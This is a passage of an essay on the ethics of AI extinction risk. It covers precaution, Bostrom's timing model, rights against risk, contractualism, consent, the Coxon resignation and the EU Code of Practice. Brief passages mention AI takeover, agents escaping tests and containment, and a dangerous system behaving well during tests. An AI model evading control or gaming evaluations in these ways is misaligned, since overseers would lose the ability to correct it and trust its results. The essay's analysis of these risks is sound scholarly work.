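Neil Manson made the general objection in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, and the remedy might itself lead to catastrophe, then the same rule both requires and forbids the remedy. Sunstein (2003) similarly calls the strong precautionary principle paralysing, because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

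The usual reply is that only realistic threats count, and Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars working on the precautionary principle seem to agree. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat by scientific standards such as coherence, precedent and analogy with known cases, but a threat can meet these standards and still be very unlikely.

A plausibility test rules out invented dangers, such as a god who punishes people for regulating software, but it is much less useful for distinguishing between the dangers in the table. Pandemics have happened many times, and states have often used better technology to dominate others. Loss of control has no precedent on that scale, but there is a detailed account of how it could happen and some early evidence from agents that broke out of their tests. All three dangers seem realistic enough to pass the test.

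The test also reintroduces probabilities to a small extent. Sunstein notes that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgment about how likely it is. A plausibility cut-off therefore has some of the same problems as a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities.

Steel agrees that a fixed cut-off is not enough, because the precaution's own dangers may meet it too. He therefore requires a precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. In practice, people first choose a safety target and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

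A rule that responds to any conceivable route to extinction fails the consistency requirement when applied to AI. It would support a prohibition, but also oppose it, because a prohibition might lead to a war over a secret data centre, and that war might conceivably kill everyone. A rule that requires a worked-out mechanism and some supporting evidence could consistently recommend a prohibition, but only if the case for loss of control met that standard and the case for such a war did not. People who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about whether each case meets the standard.

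Which policy is most efficient depends on the safety target. Pacing might greatly reduce the risk with less sacrifice than prohibition. It would not be enough to make extinction from AI practically impossible for decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that only a halt could do that.

Another solution, from Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, even if heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision, and the same applies to war in a decision about AI.

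Some philosophers argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, building a lethal AI is worse than failing to build one that would have stopped a pandemic. Steel answers that passing a regulation is also an act, so a government is responsible for the harm its precautions cause.

I think the best reply is that people can often guard against the rival catastrophe in some other way. Governments don't need a superintelligence to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines. These measures would not remove the danger of a pandemic, but they would make it a weaker reason to race. Secret development by a hostile state is harder to guard against, because the main defence is verification and nobody has yet shown that it would work.

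Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can sometimes answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. When officials can put bounds on the probabilities, they can also ask whether a policy would break even at the least favourable end of the range. For a policy costing 1 percent of American output, they need only be confident that it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 17,000. These tests do not help if officials do not know whether the policy raises or lowers the risk.

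### Bostrom's case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so delaying it could mean more of these deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

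His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

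or when *x* is below about 97 percent. The assumption about medicine does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Jones's model tolerated less risk partly because his AI only halved the death rate, whereas Bostrom's cuts it by a factor of 35.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, *m*₁ the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the remaining risk, *p*. Waiting a little longer lowers *p*, but some people die in the meantime and miss the long lives that a safe launch would have given them. The two effects balance when

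*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to that level, and launch at once if it is already lower. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

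(The percentages are shares of the remaining risk.) Waiting is often pointless if research reduces the risk very slowly, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very fast. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Even then, the model allows launch at a high risk, which is still 19 percent in the case with a 9.4-year wait.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years to live should accept a launch at a 48 percent risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, because many of them are old, sick or poor.

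He also tests other assumptions. Caring less about distant years usually lengthens the wait, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. If each extra year of life matters less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times, and the limit in the simplest model falls only from 97 to 93 percent.

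A more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause after they can. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help. On that assumption, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

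In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers learn this from tests. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction passes each test 80 percent of the time, so a single pass proves little, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The best policy is then to launch if the results are good and keep working if they are not, without fixing a date in advance. I think this is the most useful part of the paper for someone who distrusts the initial estimates, although it assumes that a dangerous system would not learn to behave well during tests.

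Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into military laboratories. Enforcement might create a lasting apparatus of control. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during a halt and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. A pause meant to be short might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead time for safety work, but notes that leads now last only a few months. Some of the pauses his model recommends last for years, so they would still need the kind of agreement he worries about.

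### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter enormously. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in a preface to the paper on an online forum, saying that he had planned to analyse their interests too but that this work "might never get done". In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept higher risks.

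Häggström also doubts the model's assumption about what present people want. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, because they care about their children, their projects and the survival of the world as well as their own life expectancy. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about asking for their consent.

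Relying on averages is a further weakness. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, but almost nobody would approve of it. Bostrom's later models give some weight to who gains and who loses, so he doesn't need to defend that case, but it shows how little we can learn from the 97 percent figure about what risk is acceptable.

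A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper in support of acceleration, even though it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom reasonably replies that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and are worth studying separately. The paper shows that delay has victims, and advocates of a decades-long halt have to take that into account. But how long to wait depends on the present risk and the speed of safety research, and nobody has a reliable figure for either, so the paper can't settle that question.

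### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should stop looking for the one correct estimate of the risk. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects its effects to spread over decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. They recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage and recover from it. Examples include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping software companies use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

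They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licensing and limits on open models. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. It also concentrates power in a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone. And if the restrictions broke down, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

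Sunstein also counts building resilience as a precaution, so the disagreement is about which precautions to take. Resilience has an advantage when nobody trusts the probabilities, because secure hospitals and power stations are worth having whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped AI agent. It also makes delay less dangerous, since a country that can contain a pandemic has less need of a superintelligence to do it.

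An obvious objection to resilience is that nobody can recover from extinction. In the table, resilience would improve the outcomes in the column where a pandemic arrives during the delay, but racing would still be worth 0 if nobody can control superintelligence. Better defences might stop an escaped system that was only somewhat more capable than people, but Scher and colleagues are worried about one that could get past those defences.

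Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system is too speculative to justify restrictions that make society more fragile in other ways. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as monitoring, limited access and security. The attack on Hugging Face fits both views, since containment failed but people dealt with the breach.

Many resilience measures are compatible with licensing or a treaty, so governments could adopt them without settling this dispute. Open models are an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders can use it, while supporters of nonproliferation want to keep the most capable models restricted. Because a government can lift a restriction later but nobody can recall published weights, there is a good precautionary reason to start by restricting the most dangerous models, provided that the government would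 lift the restriction if the danger proved small.

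## Rights, consent and the duties of those who build AI

Cost-benefit analysis and precautionary rules both help someone decide how much danger to accept. When the danger falls on 8 billion other people, those people may object that nobody had the right to accept it for them. They could object even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected losses, and even if everyone survived.

### Rights against risk

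*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) starts with a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. The man still seems to have infringed a right of the sleeper's, since a bystander could have used force to stop him and a court could punish him afterwards. If people had a right only against actual harm, he would not have infringed any right of the sleeper's.

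A right against any risk at all is too strict. Making toast carries a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving is far more dangerous. If people needed permission to impose any risk on others, they could do almost nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

The obvious compromise is a right against risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000. But suppose the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers each, the risk is one in 600,000, so he stays under the limit, and he still has no business pulling the trigger. A threshold also rewards people for spreading a risk thinly. Smith borrows an example in which a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream,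 who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The threshold rules out the pond and permits the river, although the chance that the river harms at least one person is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

The exact threshold hardly matters for the AI industry as a whole, because even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is nearly two thousand times higher than one in 500,000. The threshold matters more for individual companies. If a total risk of 1 percent were split equally among 10,000 training runs, each run would add about one in a million, and every developer could claim to be within the limit.

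The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes someone's rights, but thinks a good enough reason can justify the infringement, just as a dying person may take a stranger's medicine without asking. Smith finds it jarring that a right could give way to something as minor as wanting toast. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers requiring anyone who infringes a right to pay compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both this approach and thresholds. Compensation would be no use after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

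Madeleine Hayenhjelm suggests in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. This principle clearly applies to extinction, which nobody could repair. But nobody can repair a road death either, so the principle seems to need a threshold.

Smith's solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a man happens to pick a loaded gun from among many empty ones and it fires, the gun has worked normally, but a fatal fire caused by making toast would need some unusual fault to explain it. For AI, a lot then depends on whether a takeover would be a malfunction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover is what would normally happen if a superintelligence were trained with present methods. A developer who expects models to keep mostly doing what people ask would call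 it a freak accident, like the toast fire.

It is also unclear what people lose when a risk never causes harm. Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* bases the right not to be put at risk on autonomy. He had earlier compared risks to traps laid where somebody might walk, which leave that person fewer safe paths even if they never step on one. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, found this unconvincing. Someone who never knew about the traps and never went near them does not seem to have lost much. The comparison suits extinction better than most risks, because no one could avoid extinction by choosing another path.

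### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism offers a way to judge risks without a fixed threshold. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one. Scanlon's example is Jones, a worker getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the station has to cut the broadcast, however many millions are watching.

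When an action imposes a risk, nobody knows in advance who will have the large complaint. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

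The second vaccine is worse if we judge by the outcome (*ex post*), because about a thousand children will die and each will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. But it is better if we judge beforehand (*ex ante*). If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 9.99 with the risky vaccine and 8 with the safe one. Frick takes the *ex ante* view, because the doctors can then tell every family that they did what was best for their child. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but has changed his mind, partly because of Frick's argument.

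In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) finds that argument seductive but thinks contractualists should reject it. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of ordinary glass. He will either shoot and kill the person in that box or shoot at the other 25, who will be disfigured by flying debris and have their wellbeing lowered from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint is by far the strongest and you have to save her. If the glass is painted so that you can't see who is inside, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots the person in the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. *Ex ante* contractualism then tells you to let Zeta die, but Rüger cannot see why painting the glass should matter.

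### One percent each, or one percent for everyone

Suppose launching a superintelligence would give each of 8 billion people a 1 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80 million.

That total of 80 million expected deaths is the same whether the risks are independent, as they would roughly be if AI medicine had rare side effects, or shared, as in a takeover that kills everyone or no one. But the likely outcomes are very different. If the risks are independent, the standard deviation is only about 8,900 deaths, so the toll would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million.

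| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Most likely result | About 80 million die | Nobody dies (99%) |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically none | 1% |
| Each person's complaint, judged beforehand | A 1% chance of death | A 1% chance of death |
| Strongest complaint, judged by outcomes | Practically certain death | Death, discounted to 1% |

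The two columns are equivalent on the *ex ante* view. Someone with 40 years left loses 0.4 years on average to either risk, so if AI would give every survivor one extra year, both gambles are in that person's interest. On the *ex post* view, the independent risks are wrong to impose, because tens of millions of people will be able to complain that the launch killed them. In the shared case even the worst-off person probably survives, so the strongest complaint is only a hundredth as strong. The *ex post* view therefore has the surprising result that the gamble that could end humanity is easier to justify.

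Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, found this problem using smaller numbers. A government has to stop a disaster, and can do so either by causing one man to lose a leg or by exposing each of 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million risk of death. The second option has three versions, each with one expected death. In the first, a roulette wheel is certain to kill exactly one person. In the second, guns aimed at each person fire independently, with a 63 percent chance of killing at least one and a 26 percent chance of killing two or more. In the third, the government releases a gas that will almost certainly harm no one but might kill the whole state.

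Most people would presumably sacrifice the leg rather than release the gas. But to reach that answer, a contractualist would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, which makes it hard to explain why the football fans' complaints should not also be added up against Jones. Steuwer concludes that even *ex post* contractualists have to permit releasing the gas.

His own view is a version of *ex ante* contractualism, and he would permit the wheel too. He objects when a victim's fate is already fixed and the government just doesn't know who the victim is, as with a dust that will kill the one Californian who has a certain gene. AI is hard to classify on this view. Everyone may be in that Californian's position if a finished system already has lethal goals when its developer launches it, but nobody is if its goals are harmless. The developer doesn't know which is true, so it can't tell whether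 people have an overwhelming complaint or none.

Contractualism can also favour launching a superintelligence for the sake of the sick. If a patient will die this year without one and has an even chance of a cure with one, her complaint against delay is about fifty times as strong as a healthy person's complaint against a 1 percent risk of being killed. Contractualism does not let 8 billion healthy people add their complaints together to outweigh hers. Scanlon leaves some room to resist this conclusion, because people may reasonably reject principles that allow killing one person to save another. That objection depends on whether a 1 percent chance of killing someone is enough like killing them, which is the threshold problem again.

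### What is special about extinction

The people a superintelligence killed would also lose their children, their friends and whatever they hoped would outlast them. Contractualists can count these losses because each person could object to them on their own behalf. But for the shared risk to look as bad as the independent ones, judged by outcomes, these losses would have to make dying in an extinction a hundred times as bad as dying separately. Extinction would also spare people some grief. With independent risks, somebody with twenty close friends and relatives has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one, while a sudden extinction would leave no one to mourn.

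The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that, for a contractualist, extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who are alive. She considered four reasons why it might be wrong: it would stop people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to those alive, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepted only the last two, because a person who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and a civilisation is not a person. On her view, an AI that killed everyone would wrong its 8 billion victims, but humanity could end without anyone being wronged if everybody freely chose not to have children and was content with that.

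Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in such theories rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, a contractualist could count at least some of the future lives that dominate Bostrom's calculations, but would still have to consider each complaint separately. A serious drawback is that a couple who decided against having children would then have to justify themselves to the children they might have had.

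Frick instead argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. People can then have a reason to preserve humanity without having a reason to increase its numbers, just as someone can want the Great Sphinx to survive without wanting more sphinxes. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns answers that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. She also points out that if what matters is the capacity for reason, art and science, humanity could in principle continue without any humans, which would do little for the people an AI had replaced.

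Contractualists can consistently accept final value, because Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other. They might say that extinction is a terrible loss as well as a wrong to its victims. But they would still need a way to weigh that loss against the dying patient's claim, and contractualism doesn't supply one.

### Who could consent for humanity

If the people at risk consented, most of these objections would disappear. Even if building superintelligence is like risky surgery, as Bostrom suggests, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult just because the odds are good, and a benefit to the patient does not justify failing to ask first.

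Unanimous consent to building advanced AI is impossible. Small children cannot give it, and any one of billions of other people could block the project by refusing. A unanimity rule would also be unfair to patients who want the technology, since they never agreed to do without it. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service does not provide the missing consent, because a customer cannot accept a risk on behalf of other people.

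Democratic approval is a weaker but realistic standard. People often accept a decision they voted against if they had a fair say in it. A law passed by Congress would give Americans that say, but they are about 4 percent of the people at risk. The UN formally represents nearly everyone, though many of its member governments never won a free election.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that an unrepresentative set of values had shaped the study of human extinction. They called it the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that technology will transform humanity, and great concern for the very long-term future. Most people do not share those values, so Cremer and Kemp thought a small group who did should not decide which dangers count or what sacrifices others should make to avoid them. They wanted researchers to separate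 the study of how humanity might die out from theories about its ideal future, to bring in people with other views, and to open their policy recommendations to democratic control.

This criticism applies to both sides of the AI debate. A company that decides a 10 percent risk is worth taking for a much better future is imposing its values on everyone else, and so is a research institute that designs a halt lasting decades. But the institute's halt would take effect only if governments adopted it, whereas a company can train its next model without asking anyone.

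One way to consult the public is a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, hear from experts and then make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. In 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. An assembly on superintelligence could say how much risk ordinary people would accept for a cure for cancer, but it could not settle how dangerous superintelligence is, and governments would be free to ignore its answer.

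Human rights law offers people some protection even when nobody has consulted them. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states' duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for states and companies to govern frontier models under human rights law, Common Dreams reports. The "reasonably foreseeable" standard avoids a numerical threshold, but a government that considers extinction from AI unrealistic will say it has no such duty.

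### Good character and professional codes

Until there is a law or a vote, much depends on the people who build AI. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that fixed rules and calculations are not enough, because it has become too hard to foresee where new technologies will lead. She concludes that people need habits of character that hold up in unfamiliar situations, and lists twelve, including honesty, humility, courage and self-control.

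Virtue ethics is useful for judging conduct under uncertainty. A researcher who privately gives extinction a 10 percent chance but tells reporters only about the benefits is being dishonest, whatever the true probability. The framework is less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because it doesn't produce a number, and an honest, humble engineer could still build something lethal.

Professional codes turn some of this into duties. Members of the IEEE, the engineers' association, promise to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members must report signs of risks that could lead to harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing. The code also warns that misguided reports can do harm. It says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's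 future risks, its makers should keep reassessing them as people use it, or not deploy it.

That last rule, if followed strictly, would stop AI developers from releasing a superintelligence that nobody could monitor. It helps less with dangers that arise during training, because it concerns deployment. The codes are also much weaker than a doctor's obligations. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising, but the ACM can at most expel a member, who could still train AI models because that requires neither the ACM's approval nor a licence.

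### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also quotes him calling the race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". This objection concerns legitimacy as much as danger, and it would still apply however careful Anthropic was.

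Jacob Coxon had little to gain financially. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This makes him more believable, but it doesn't make him better informed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He warned about how competition would affect companies' judgement as AI systems became more powerful.

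He suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though a commenter quoted in The Indian Express's *‘Gambling with our lives’* complained that he had offered "zero solutions". In any case, the codes ask engineers to disclose a danger, and engineers should do so even before they know how to fix it.

The case for staying is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should be the ones to do it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes a post in which Coxon attributes this reasoning to Anthropic's staff, who "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The argument has some force, because if everyone who worried about extinction resigned, the same companies would carry on with less cautious staff, and outsiders would lose their best source of information.

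But the argument for staying depends on the job. If a safety researcher leaves, their work may go undone. A pretraining researcher who stays makes the models more capable, which brings the danger closer unless the company uses its lead to slow down or to make rivals safer. Staff at every company can also make the same argument. If the staff of five developers each believe that the other four are reckless, all five companies will race while their staff believe they are acting responsibly.

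Employees can also stay and speak out, as the signatories of the July letter on pacing did. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both still work there, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of candour.

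That tolerance has not been universal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks, so it might not have covered someone in Coxon's position.

Speaking openly about the risk also makes staying at Anthropic harder to defend. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent, people outside the company can fairly ask him what gives Anthropic the right to continue. He could answer that a world without Anthropic would be more dangerous. That may be true, but it is a claim about expected value made by people with a stake in the answer, and nobody outside the company has agreed to be bound by it.

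## AI ethics principles, present harms and the objection to the extinction focus

AI ethics also has its own frameworks. Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have published lists of principles for AI, mostly with systems such as hiring software and facial recognition in mind. Some of the field's best-known researchers think that attention should stay on such systems and that talk of extinction does harm.

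### The lists of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics principles to see whether a global consensus was forming. The most common principles were transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely on what each principle meant and how to put it into practice.

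In 2019 the IEEE published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has eight general principles, including human rights, accountability and awareness of misuse. The 2016 and 2017 drafts had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but the 2019 edition does not.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, sets out four values and ten principles. Neither list mentions extinction. UNESCO comes closest when it remarks that AI could in the long term challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", which is a worry about dignity and self-understanding. The Recommendation is voluntary, and the United States was not a UNESCO member when it was adopted.

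### A training run with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe

Suppose a developer's own experts think a planned training run has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Should the developer start it?

The most relevant principle is avoiding harm. Where an AI system might harm people, UNESCO calls for a risk assessment and measures to "preclude" the harm. Read literally, that forbids the run, but it also forbids software that reads X-rays, because the software will sometimes miss a tumour. A strict right against risk has the same problem, since it would forbid even making toast. UNESCO also says that an AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim. Curing cancer is a legitimate aim, but the principle doesn't help anyone decide whether a 1 percent chance of extinction is proportionate to it.

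A chief executive who personally approves the training run complies with UNESCO's principle of human oversight, although that principle sounds stricter. It says that people should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible and, as a rule, should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. UNESCO also assumes that people will cede control only in limited contexts and will remain responsible, but the danger in a loss of control is that they could not take it back.

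Transparency and responsibility have clearer implications. Transparency means the developer should normally disclose the estimate, although UNESCO allows exceptions for security. Responsibility means an identifiable person or company should answer for the result. Nobody could be held to account after an extinction, so the useful measures are those that work beforehand, such as audits and protection for whistleblowers, both of which UNESCO recommends.

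| Principle | What it settles about the run | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding harm | The developer must assess and reduce the risk | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Human oversight | A person must make the decision | Which person, and who can overrule them |
| Transparency | The developer should normally disclose the risk | What anyone can do after learning of it |
| Responsibility | Somebody identifiable must answer for the run | Who could hold them to account after an extinction |
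| Fairness | The benefits should reach everyone | Whether sharing the benefits justifies the risk |

The lists were not written as decision rules, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. UNESCO leaves conflicts between principles to a "contextual assessment" and asks states to pass laws. Those laws would have to set a limit on the risk and establish an authority able to enforce it.

### Loss of control in the European Code

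The European Union has gone further with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

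A developer that signs the Code has to write down and justify the level of each risk it considers acceptable. It then works out how its model might escape control, tests the model and estimates the risk. If the risk is too high by its own criteria, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the developer must use the result to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. The developer gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

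So the developer in the example could not ignore the 1 percent estimate or keep it from regulators. It could still set its own limit at 1 percent, justify that limit and proceed, unless the AI Office rejected the justification. The developer must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it could apparently report that they have no influence.

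The Code requires the full assessment only before release and under certain later conditions, although ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the process as applying to every major decision, including a large training run. Earlier in development, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training compute. A dangerous training run could therefore begin before anyone had done the full assessment.

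The Code's signatories also accept the precautionary principle where science does not yet allow a complete assessment. In practice, they should consider where current trends are heading when they list the risks. This is a weak form of precaution because it affects which dangers a company looks for but not whether it must stop.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way.

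### The case against focusing on extinction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on the wrong problems. They argued that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power. Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*, citing harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

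The moral argument for focusing on present harms is strong. A man jailed overnight because software matched his face to someone else's has a complaint that doesn't depend on any forecast. A government can also find out what went wrong and fix it, whereas nobody knows which measures would prevent a superintelligence from taking over.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that took the same side: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The House of Lords has also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe. That paper argues that the usual lists of immediate harms do not adequately describe the dangers to poorer countries either. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were doing damage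 before large language models existed. One of its authors accuses the extinction framing of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

Another complaint is that fear of extinction helps AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. The *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. Thorstad thinks it lets companies look safety-minded while they avoid dealing with the harms they cause now. Gebru doubts the sincerity of people who warn of disaster after investing heavily in the technology.

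### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and criticise the beliefs behind the race to build AGI. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL for these beliefs. According to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, it stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

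In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for building AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of that movement survive among people who build AGI, and that they use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. One historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

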